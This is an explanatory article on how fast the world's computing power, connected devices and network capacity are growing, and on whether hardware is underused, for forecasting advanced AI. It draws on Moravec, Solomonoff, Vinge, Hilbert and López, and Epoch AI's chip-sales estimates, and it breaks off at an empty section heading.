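# How fast computing power, connected machines and data are growing, and whether existing hardware is underused

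## The argument from computing power to the arrival of advanced AI

Computing power is the number of elementary operations a machine can carry out each second. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have studied it since the 1970s, partly because it is one of the few inputs to AI they can measure. They ask how much of it exists, how fast the total grows, and how much of it does useful work. The answers affect estimates of when AI systems might match people at most kinds of mental work, and how abruptly that could happen. If existing machines are far from fully exploited, better programs could bring large gains without new hardware. Otherwise, much of the progress has to wait for new chips and power stations.

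### Units and terms

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The size of a computing job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it does each second. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that producing Grok 4, a language model from the company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that many estimates use as a reference, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that AI programs can use. At that speed, one chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 8,000 years, to do the job, and 100,000 chips would need about a month. Real runs take longer because chips do not sustain their peak speed and because much of the work needs a more precise number format, at which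 the H100 is slower.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double, and it follows from the yearly growth factor g:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Global AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The doubling time is therefore 12 × ln 2 / ln 3.3, or 7.0 months. The 90% confidence interval for growth, 2.7 to 4.1 times a year, corresponds to doubling times of 6 to 8 months. People sometimes divide 12 months by half the growth factor instead, which gives a similar 7.3 months here, but at tenfold growth a year it gives 2.4 months rather than the correct 3.6.

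The growth rate of 3.3 times a year is no longer current. Epoch AI fitted it to the computing power of chips sold each quarter, over a period that includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate a tenfold increase takes 30 months, compared with 23 months at 3.3 times a year.

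Training is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or work from it. Language models read and write text in tokens, units a little shorter than a word on average, so forecasters count training data and model output in tokens. A developer trains a model once and can then copy it onto any number of machines, so forecasters need separate estimates of the hardware required to train a model and to run it.

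### The hardware argument

The oldest forecasts of this kind rest mainly on the price of computing. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, reconstructs their reasoning in steps. Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and denser chips, will produce cheap processors with the power of a human brain by, say, 2040. These processors will lead to human-level AI within 30 years. Human-level AI will then improve itself rapidly, so an "intelligence explosion" will follow by 2070.

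The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known numbers for this argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, nervous tissue whose function robot vision programs can roughly reproduce. Those programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. In 1998 the largest supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec thought nobody would use one to imitate a single person, so he asked when a brain's worth of computing would cost about $1,000, and the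 price trend pointed to the 2020s.

Moravec was about right on hardware. An H100 costs $25,000, according to Epoch AI's chip data. If one 8-bit operation counts as one of Moravec's instructions, an assumption that favors the chip, an H100 has about 20 times the computing power he estimated for the brain, so matching one brain costs roughly $1,250.

The estimate for the brain is much less certain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his estimate rose from 10^12 operations per second in the early 1970s to 10^13 in the mid-1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. The last tenfold increase came from scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by volume instead of by number of neurons. As a check, he compared the estimate with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure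 for the brain. The match supports the estimate only if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec called plausible but had not measured.

His forecast date nonetheless stayed between 2020 and 2030 through the last of these revisions. Much of the argument's appeal comes from its tolerance for errors in the target. When the computing power a dollar buys doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by little more than three years.

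Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already made a forecast of this type. Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, guessed that hardware with the power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the cost would halve every four years. Ten thousand such machines, enough in his view to match the world's computer scientists, would fall from $100 billion to $100 million by 2025. He then supposed that the machines would help to make computing cheaper. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, starting at 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

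dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Spending adds researchers, and researchers make the cost fall faster. With A set to 0.1733, a community of size 1 halves the cost every four years. Under these equations, c becomes infinite in about 11 years if each year's spending would buy a tenth of an artificial community at starting prices. Solomonoff took this to mean that the equations break down, and estimated only that growth would be at least a hundredfold over those 11 years.

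He did not think hardware was enough. He called a general theory of problem solving the "most critical bottleneck" and put it anywhere from 1 to 50 years away. In an afterthought, he said his cost estimate for brain hardware might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. If the cost halves every four years, even a factor of 10 adds only 13 years of delay, much less than the 49-year range in his estimate for the theory.

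In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) extrapolated the same hardware trends to predict machines of greater-than-human intelligence. He said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the software to need many false starts, so he thought such machines would appear only after hardware had become far more powerful than the brain, which forecasters now call hardware overhang.

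In 2003, Vinge returned to his 1993 essay. He stood by its dates but added what he considered the strongest argument against them, that people might build computers with enough raw power and still be unable to organise the parts into anything superhuman. He expressed this as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Going from a thousand units of hardware to a million would double what software can achieve, and the next doubling would require a trillion. Exponential growth in hardware would therefore bring only slow, steady gains in software. Vinge (2005), *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, sketched a future in which unmanageable software also holds back physics and materials research, until hardware itself levels off.

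### Whether software follows hardware

Sandberg notes that critics usually attack the step from cheap processors to human-level AI. Moravec supported that step with historical evidence. He wrote that general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) because budgets shrank and more research groups shared them, and the field stagnated. After 1990 the power per program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. Computer chess, which always had access to large machines, improved throughout both periods.

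The pattern is suggestive, but methods and training data also improved in the 1990s, and we cannot separate the causes from the history alone. The economist Robin Hanson made a different point in an exchange with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec 1998). He observed that if the computer on the median researcher's desk drives progress, one could speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. AI companies have since partly done the first of these. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

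John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, held the opposite view. By Moravec's account, McCarthy wrote in the 1970s that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, joking that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Sandberg's view in 2010 fell between the two. He and Carl Shulman found a real link between hardware and performance, but it was weak in many domains, and software improvements often produced bigger jumps. Hardware had increased a billionfold since 1970 without anything close to a proportional gain in intelligence. This judgment predates the large language models of the 2020s, so it is poor evidence of how hardware affects current methods.

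*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, 2012) describes several ways in which more hardware and larger datasets can speed up AI. There are older examples of each.

The simplest way more computing power can advance AI is brute force. A program can search more possibilities without evaluating any of them better. Deep Blue, for example, examined 200 million chess positions a second. More computing power also allows more experiments. Moravec mentions vision programs that took about an hour to find objects in clutter at 10 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS the same test takes under four seconds, so a researcher can try a thousand variants in the time one used to take.

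Faster computers also make larger datasets usable. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on letter features that programmers had designed by hand. Above 100 MIPS, some programs learned unusual typefaces from examples. Cheap computers also attract more researchers. Sandberg doubts how much the extra researchers would speed up progress, since some insights have to come one after another, and 10,000 people working for one year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

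None of these routes implies a fixed relationship between hardware and progress. Brute force succeeds by using computation in place of knowledge, so a field that advances this way may leave behind programs that someone could later make far more efficient.

### Three meanings of "underused"

Claims that the world underuses its hardware can mean three different things, and an estimate of one is no evidence about the others.

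Existing computers may be idle, or they may be busy with something other than AI. In 1998, supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure for the brain, but their owners needed them for physical simulations. By 2004 several supercomputers exceeded 10 trillion operations per second, but roboticists could not use any of them. Anyone who wants to take over busy machines has to outbid their present users.

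A busy chip may deliver less than its rated speed, often because its arithmetic units wait for data. They wait because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo and Fleming, 2026) finds that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubles every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory) double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 130 times in a decade, and memory size and bandwidth grow about 8 times. Better design can narrow the gap. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in one year, while rated computing power grew 2.6 times.

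A chip can run all day at full speed on a program that needs far more computation than the task requires. McCarthy and Moravec disagreed by eight orders of magnitude about how much computing power a human-level program needs, and inspecting the hardware could not have settled the disagreement. McCarthy thought machines that ran at about 1 MIPS were sufficient, while Moravec's figure for the brain is 100 million MIPS.

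Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip works half the hours of the day, delivers 40% of its rated speed while working, and runs a program that does ten times the necessary computation. Fixing these would give gains of 2, 2.5 and 10, or 50 in total. Using the chip fully accounts for only a factor of 5, and that gain is strictly limited because a chip cannot work more than 24 hours a day or exceed its true peak speed. Nobody knows the limit on gains from better programs. The usual mistake is to confuse one kind of figure with another. "40% utilisation" can mean that a chip is busy 40% of the time or that it delivers 40% of its peak speed while busy, and someone who mistakes the second for the first will look for idle machines that do not exist.

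### The questions in order

An estimator has to establish how much hardware there is before asking what share of it goes to waste, and has to know both before judging what new software could do with it. That gives the following order:

1. How much computing power does the world have, and how much does it add each year?
2. How many machines can work together, and how fast are the links between them?
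3. How much data exists, and how much of it can AI use?
4. How much further can computing power grow?
5. Who uses the chips, and how many sit idle?
6. How much of its rated capacity does a busy chip deliver?
7. How well would today's best programs run on old computers?
8. How much less computation do AI models need each year for the same result?
9. What would spare hardware do once the software for advanced AI exists?
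10. When, given all of this, is advanced AI likely to arrive?

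## Counting the world's computing power

To estimate the world's computing power, researchers multiply the number of machines of each type by the speed of one machine and add up the results. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López published the best-known inventory in 2011. It covers 60 technologies between 1986 and 2007, including books, vinyl records and television, because they also wanted to measure how much information people store and send. They estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, and that this capacity had grown 58% a year since 1986.

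*Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate* (López and Hilbert, 2012) explains that the computing figures are based on how many devices of each type are installed and how fast each one is. These numbers came from about 300 sources, including supercomputer rankings and speed tests of home computers. The resulting total is a maximum, because a desktop computer that is switched off adds as much to it as one that runs all day, so it doesn't show how much of the capacity people used.

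Estimates of the world's computing power depend heavily on what counts as a computer. General-purpose machines include personal computers, servers, supercomputers, games consoles, phones and pocket calculators. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) adds three kinds of specialised chip: signal processors in devices such as modems, microcontrollers in cars and appliances, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw images on screens. With these chips included, the 2007 total was 1.96 × 10^20 instructions per second, of which general-purpose machines supplied only 3%. By then, GPUs supplied more than any other category. Using Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for a brain, the world's general-purpose machines in 2007 had the computing power of 64,000 brains, or about 2 million with the specialised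 chips included.

The 2012 article, which uses updated data, gives a growth rate of 61% a year for general-purpose computing power. Its totals roughly confirm this. General-purpose machines accounted for 41% of the 7.3 × 10^14 instructions per second available in 1986, or 3.0 × 10^14, and 3% of the 2007 total, or 5.9 × 10^18. That is a 20,000-fold increase in 21 years, or about 60% a year. The computing power of specialised chips grew faster, at 86% a year.

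### From revenue to chips

The AI chips of the 2020s descend from those graphics cards. Epoch AI's count covers only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers, so it leaves out gaming GPUs and the processors in cars, phones and ordinary computers. Chip companies seldom publish how many units they sell. For Nvidia, the largest of them, Epoch AI therefore works backwards from revenue. The calculation for the H100 and its close relative the H200 goes as follows, for the financial year from February 2024 to January 2025:

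1. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of "compute" revenue, which excludes networking equipment. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of such revenue comes from hardware, and the rest from software and cloud services. At 97%, hardware brought in $99 billion.
2. Nvidia's comments to investors indicate how sales divided among chip models. The H100 and H200 had about 80%, or $79 billion.
3. Epoch AI estimates that the average price in 2024 was between $25,000 and $32,000. Reports for late 2024 gave only $20,000 to $25,000, and Epoch AI adjusted its range upwards to allow for revenue from complete servers and for sales figures that Nvidia's chief executive disclosed. The central estimate of $28,200 gives 2.8 million chips.
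4. Each of these chips counts as one H100-equivalent, so the result is 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's separate estimates for the four quarters of 2024 add up to 2.7 million chips. The price per chip is the least reliable input. The same revenue corresponds to 2.5 million chips at $32,000 each, or 3.2 million at $25,000. Reported prices for the same chip can differ by a third because some customers buy bare chips and others buy complete servers.

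The conversion in step 4 matters more for other chips. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. The H20, a slowed-down version that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules, counts as 0.15. It made up about 13% of revenue that year. At $12,200 each, that is roughly a million chips, but only 160,000 H100-equivalents. One B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as 2.5.

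Those figures from the chief executive, Jensen Huang, also provide a check on the method, though not a fully independent one, because Epoch AI took them into account in setting the price. Huang disclosed that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 6 million Blackwells outside China, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the number of Blackwell chips was 3 million. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Because the first estimate is too high and the second too low, the errors partly cancel in total computing power. The model's total is 10.7 million H100-equivalents, 7% below the 11.6 million from Huang's figures.

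Epoch AI has less evidence for its estimates of the other designers' chips. Google buys its chips, called TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI divides Google's estimated spending by a price calculated from component costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on one company disclosure and what is known about Amazon's large data centres, and for Huawei, on outside analysts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% confidence intervals have an upper bound about twice the lower bound, and the Amazon figures are the least certain.

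### The total

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports. In operations per second that is

20 × 10^6 × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 4 × 10^22

or 400 million times Moravec's figure for one brain, if an 8-bit operation again stands in for one of his instructions. It is also 200 times the 2007 total for all computers and specialised chips, though that comparison is loose, since an instruction on a 2007 processor could do more than one operation on short numbers.

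Two other figures are easy to confuse with this one. The five largest designers had also shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. This matches the total in H100-equivalents only by coincidence, because many of the chips are much slower than an H100 and the newest are more than twice as fast. Nvidia made about half of the chips but supplied two-thirds of the computing power. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Its data stopped partway through the last quarter of 2025, because company accounts for the rest were not yet out, so the difference between that total and the later figure of 20 million does not measure four months of growth.

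### Stock and additions

The stock is all the computing power that exists on a given date, and the flow is what chipmakers add over a period. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates gives both, in millions of H100-equivalents. The 2025 row uses the rounded total of 20 million.

| Year | Added during the year | Total at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
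| 2025 | about 13 | about 20 |

Epoch AI's growth rates of 3.3 and 2.5 times a year both measure growth in the computing power added each quarter, not in the total stock. They differ mainly because only the older rate includes the 2023 boom. The total stock grew 4.4-fold in 2024 and 2.9-fold in 2025.

Stock and flow grow at the same rate only after the flow has grown steadily for a long time. In any single year,

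growth of stock = 1 + (additions during the year / stock at the start)

If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, they come to about 33 million, and the stock of 20 million grows by a factor of 1 + 33/20, or 2.6. If additions grow 2.5 times again in 2027, the stock would grow by a factor close to 2.5 that year. If additions instead stayed flat at 33 million, the stock would still grow by a factor of 1.6 in 2027 and 1.4 in 2028. The world's computing power would therefore keep growing after sales stopped growing, but more slowly each year.

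This calculation also gives a rough total of 53 million H100-equivalents, or 10^23 operations per second, for the end of 2026. Two recent findings fit the calculation. Li found the same growth in rated computing power, a factor of 2.6 in one year. According to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated Google's chips in the same quarter of 2025 at 0.8 million H100-equivalents, so they grew by a similar factor, 2.5. The TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone have more computing power than the table's total for AI at the end of 2023.

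### Spending and price-performance

Additions grow because buyers spend more and because each dollar buys more computation. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year. The second factor is price-performance, the operations per second that one dollar buys. Over the long run it has doubled roughly every 2.5 years, which is 1.32 times a year, and other estimates run up to about 1.4. The products are

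1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2

1.7 × 1.4 = 2.4

Both fall a little short of the observed 2.5. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a higher figure for recent years, with the average dollar spent on AI chips buying 49% more performance each year since 2023. With that figure, the product is 1.7 × 1.49 = 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 57% of the growth and cheaper computation for 43%.

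The close match is partly luck. Capital spending includes buildings and power equipment, and the share that goes to chips can change. The 49% figure is also adjusted for inflation, while the spending figure is not. More importantly, price-performance rises unevenly. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. When spending grows 70% in a year, it adds 1.7 times as much computing power as the year before if price-performance is flat, and 3.4 times as much if price-performance doubles. In some recent data, growth in additions appears to be slowing further, but a lull between chip generations would produce the same pattern. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026.

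The averages hide large differences between chips. The last column divides Epoch AI's approximate price by the chip's rating.

| Nvidia chip | Price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
| H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| H20 | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |
| B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $15,000 |
| B300 | $43,000 | 2.5 | $17,000 |

From the A100 to the B200, the price of a chip tripled, but the price per unit of computation fell by 60%. People who look only at chip prices wrongly conclude that AI computing is getting more expensive.

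### Moore's law and the speed of chips

Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the period to two years, which is growth of 41% a year. The law is often used to explain why computation gets cheaper. It does not directly predict speed or price, although for decades both improved as transistor counts rose.

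Nvidia's data-centre chips have beaten that rate on the measures that matter for AI. Del Sozzo and Fleming estimated these trends for chips released from the mid-2000s through 2025:

| Quantity | Doubling time in years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit numbers | 1.43 | 62% |
| Speed, 32-bit numbers | 1.67 | 51% |
| Speed, 64-bit numbers | 2.05 to 3.79 | 20% to 40% |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 | 23% |
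| Release price | 5.03 | 15% |
| Power consumption | 15 | 5% |

Chips became faster partly because transistors were packed more densely and partly because the designs became more specialised. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits called Tensor Cores, which speed up the main operation in AI programs by multiplying small blocks of numbers in one step. It gave less priority to 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI does not. The same chips would therefore have improved much more slowly for someone running climate models.

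Dividing speed by price gives performance per dollar, and for doubling times this means subtracting reciprocals:

1 / (1/1.43 − 1/5.03) = 2.0 years

Performance per dollar at 16-bit precision has doubled about every two years, or grown 41% a year, the same rate as Moore's law. Performance per watt, calculated by the same method, has doubled about every 1.6 years. Both figures are rough, because prices and power use have risen almost twice as fast for Nvidia's best chips as for its whole data-centre range.

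The study's 41% is based on launch prices and Epoch AI's 49% on what buyers spent each quarter, so the two could differ even if both were exact. Spending data are better for explaining how fast capacity grew, because only chips that someone buys add capacity. The longer record of launch prices is a safer guide to the future, because Epoch AI's figure covers the period since 2023, which contains only one large jump.

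Differences in number format can distort any of these trends. Halving the length of a number roughly doubles a chip's speed, so comparing an old chip's 16-bit speed with a new chip's 4-bit speed overstates the improvement in the circuits by a factor of about four. "Huang's law", a claim about rapid GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, mixes formats like this, and Del Sozzo and Fleming find that doing so nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Shorter numbers bring real gains when programs can use them, as most AI programs now can. But AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and the little room left to shrink is one of several limits on further growth.

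An estimate should therefore use one number format throughout. Epoch AI uses 8 bits. The 2025 total of 4 × 10^22 operations per second would be about 2 × 10^22 for the same chips if counted in 16-bit operations.

### Sold, running and useful

Chips start work some time after they are sold. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and later that year that this had fallen to weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, before any data centre receives the machine. If chips start work three months after they are sold, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running at that point. If the delay is six months, about 12 million were.

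Fast growth makes short delays costly. When a stock grows by a factor g each year and chips take L years to start work, the share not yet running is

1 − g^(−L)

If the stock of computing power grows 2.9-fold a year (g = 2.9), a three-month delay before new chips are switched on leaves 23% of the stock not yet running, and a six-month delay leaves 41%. In an industry growing 10% a year, a six-month delay would affect only 5%. These chips are in warehouses, in transit or awaiting installation, so they are not idle capacity that better software could use.

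Retired chips affect the total much less. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have broken down or been scrapped, and nobody is sure how long AI chips last. But the chips it counts from 2022 and 2023 add up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so the 2025 total would be 8% lower if all of them had been scrapped.

Relying on peak speed is a larger problem. The B300 has the same 8-bit rating as the B200 but costs about $6,000 more, mostly because it has more memory. That memory adds nothing to the chip's count in H100-equivalents, but it helps in practice because chips that run finished models often wait for data. The H20 shows the same weakness in the unit, though Chinese buyers paid a high price per operation partly because US rules barred them from better Nvidia chips. H100-equivalents are good for adding up hardware but a poor guide to how many answers it can produce. *Changing how we measure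 AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that also includes memory and communication between chips.

### A thousandfold since 2022?

Epoch AI estimates that AI capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. At that rate, it grows 88-fold between the end of March 2022 and the end of 2025, and 290-fold by the end of 2026. This does not support the statement by Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, that capacity rose a thousandfold from early 2022. A thousandfold increase would take 5.8 years, until January 2028. Even at a factor of 4.1 a year, the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval, capacity would grow only about 800-fold by the end of 2026.

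The most likely explanation is that the running total begins near zero. Epoch AI's data start with Nvidia's sales from 31 January 2022, so the total at the end of March, 46,554 H100-equivalents, covers only two months of sales by one company. It leaves out Google's own chips and the A100s that Nvidia had sold before then, starting in June 2020. The 20 million of late 2025 is about 430 times that starting total, and the projected 53 million for the end of 2026 is about 1,100 times.

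If the chips already in use equalled just one year of sales at the spring 2022 rate, about 285,000 H100-equivalents, the starting stock would be 330,000 instead of 47,000. The increase by the end of 2025 would then fall to 60-fold, and the increase by the end of 2026 to 160-fold. The true starting stock was probably larger, which would make both increases even smaller.

Quarterly sales avoid most of this problem because they do not depend on earlier sales. They rose from 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2022 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, a 55-fold increase in three and a quarter years. That is 3.4 times a year, close to Epoch AI's fitted rate. Even this rate is slightly too high, because part of the rise comes from wider coverage. Amazon, AMD and Huawei enter the data only in 2024, and their chips made up a quarter of the computing power recorded in the first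 three months of that year. The rate since 2024, 2.5 times a year, is not inflated in this way, which is another reason to prefer it for projections.

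## Counting connected machines and the speed of the links between them

The total of 20 million H100-equivalents is for the world's AI chips counted as one pool, and excludes billions of phones and home computers. Scattered machines can work on one problem only if they can exchange data fast enough. How much of this hardware could be used together therefore depends on how many machines are connected and how fast the connections are.

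### People, subscriptions and things

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, publishes the official counts. ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026. It also raised its estimate for 2025 from 6.0 to 6.1 billion. The revised series therefore shows growth of 200 million people, rather than the 300 million found by comparing the 2026 estimate with the original one for 2025.

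The nearest official figure for equipment is the number of subscriptions. There were 9.2 billion mobile subscriptions in 2025, or 112 for every 100 people, according to ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025). Many people hold more than one, and some subscriptions are used by machines rather than people. But fixed broadband has only about 1.6 billion subscriptions, or 20 for every 100 people, because a household usually shares one.

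Companies that follow the market count the other connected devices, such as meters, cameras and household appliances. Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook* puts their number at 22.3 billion at the end of 2025 and forecasts 47.1 billion for 2031. About four in five use short-range radio. IoT Analytics, a market research firm, estimates 21.1 billion for the end of 2025.

These counts are a poor measure of computing power. Transforma Insights, another research firm, expects electronic shelf labels, the small displays that show prices in shops, to be among the most numerous connected devices by 2035. If each of Ericsson's 22.3 billion things could do a billion operations a second, a high estimate for a shelf label, together they would equal about 11,000 H100s. If the true average is a hundred times higher, they would equal about 1.1 million.

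Phones are a more serious candidate. Makers of recent high-end phones advertise tens of trillions of low-precision operations a second. If five billion phones averaged 5 trillion, a number chosen only for illustration, together they could perform 2.5 × 10^22 operations a second, more than half the total for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The raw capacity outside data centres may therefore be large. But phones run on batteries, have little memory and spend most of the day in someone's pocket, and the links between them are slow.

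Device counts are also a poor guide to growth. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by...*, split the growth of general-purpose computing between 1986 and 2007 into two parts. The number of devices grew 8% a year and the performance of the average device 49%:

1.08 × 1.49 = 1.61

Over 21 years, the number of devices grew fivefold and each became about 4,000 times as fast, so nearly all of the growth came from speed.

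### How fast communication grows

Two-way telecommunication, which includes telephone calls and the internet, grew more slowly than computing. Hilbert and López found that it grew 28% a year over the same period, or 175-fold in 21 years. General-purpose computing grew about 20,000-fold, but that figure measures the most that the machines could do, while the telecommunication figure covers only information that people actually sent. Hilbert and López also adjusted the telecommunication figure for compression, so that a file compressed to half its length still counts as the same amount of information.

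The 28% is an average over a period of rapid acceleration. Hilbert's breakdown shows growth of 8% a year from 1986 to 1993, 25% from 1993 to 2000 and 56% from 2000 to 2007, as broadband spread. This made the average an unreliable basis for predicting growth after 2007, and growth has since slowed. Since 2021, traffic has grown 16% a year on fixed broadband and 19% on mobile networks, according to ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster, but fixed networks still carry most* (2025). These figures count bytes without Hilbert and López's adjustment, so the comparison is approximate. They are also based on incomplete reporting, since only 29% of countries supplied ITU with data on fixed traffic and 37% on mobile traffic.

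Traffic measures use, so slow growth may simply mean that households have as much video as they want. In high-income countries the average fixed line carries 505 gigabytes a month, or 1.5 megabits a second, which is 1.5% of the capacity of a line rated at 100 megabits a second. Home connections are therefore idle most of the time, but even a fully used one would be too slow for training a large AI model.

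### Moving two terabytes

A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. When many machines train one model together, each works on different data, and after every step they combine the changes they have calculated. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, has 2 terabytes of changes to exchange. That is 1.6 × 10^13 bits, and over a 100-megabit home line it takes

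1.6 × 10^13 / 10^8 = 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours

Network speeds are usually in bits and file sizes in bytes. Someone who forgets the factor of eight gets 5.6 hours instead.

| Link | Speed | Time for 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Home line | 100 megabits/s | 44 hours |
| Fast home fibre | 1 gigabit/s | 4.4 hours |
| Typical network link of one H100 to other servers | 400 gigabits/s | 40 seconds |
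| Link between H100s in one server | 900 gigabytes/s | 2.2 seconds |

The last figure is a little optimistic because Nvidia's 900 gigabytes a second adds up both directions. Sending alone takes 4.4 seconds. The 44 hours is also optimistic, because home lines are often much slower at sending than at receiving.

One exchange over the home line would use as much data as an average fixed line in a rich country carries in four months, and training needs a great many exchanges. If a run has 100,000 steps, a reasonable number chosen for illustration, the exchanges alone would take about 500 years over the home line and less than three days at 900 gigabytes a second. Real systems divide the model among chips so that no single link has to carry everything, but the faster link is still 72,000 times as fast as the home line.

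The ITU estimates that the world's internet users generated about 8.8 × 10^21 bytes of traffic in 2025. That averages 280 terabytes a second, equal to the combined rated link speed of about 310 H100 chips. A large data centre has hundreds of thousands of such chips.

### What volunteers' computers have achieved

Some problems need almost no communication between machines. In volunteer computing, people let a research project use their idle machines. A central server sends each machine a small task, and the machine works alone for hours or days before returning a short result. If a task requires eight hours of computation and a 10-megabyte download, the download takes less than a second on a 100-megabit-per-second line.

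The largest effort of this kind was Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million. Its scientists conservatively estimated its peak speed at 1.01 × 10^18 operations a second, several times that of the fastest supercomputer at the time. Volunteers' machines simulated a total of 0.1 seconds of protein movement, which is a large amount because each step of a simulation covers only a few millionths of a billionth of a second.

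BOINC, a program developed at the University of California, Berkeley, lets volunteers run computations for many projects on their own devices. Its founder, David Anderson, reported in 2020 that about 700,000 active devices together supplied an average of 9.3 × 10^16 operations a second. Projects have used it to look for radio signals from other civilisations and for pulsars, the spinning remnants of dead stars.

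The problems that suited volunteers' computers could all be split into independent pieces. One machine can search a stretch of a radio recording without needing results from the others. In a protein simulation, each moment depends on the one before, so Folding@home ran many short simulations separately and combined their results statistically. Volunteers also switch off their machines without warning and sometimes return wrong answers. A project can then send the same task to someone else, but this is practical only when no other machine is waiting for the result.

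Folding@home's capacity was small by the standards of AI. An H100's ordinary arithmetic units are rated at about 67 trillion operations a second at 32-bit precision, which suits much of the project's work. At that rate, 15,000 H100s would match Folding@home's peak. The scientists got this computing power free from volunteers, but a million devices provided less than a fifth of the computing power of the largest AI data centre of August 2024.

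### Training that communicates rarely

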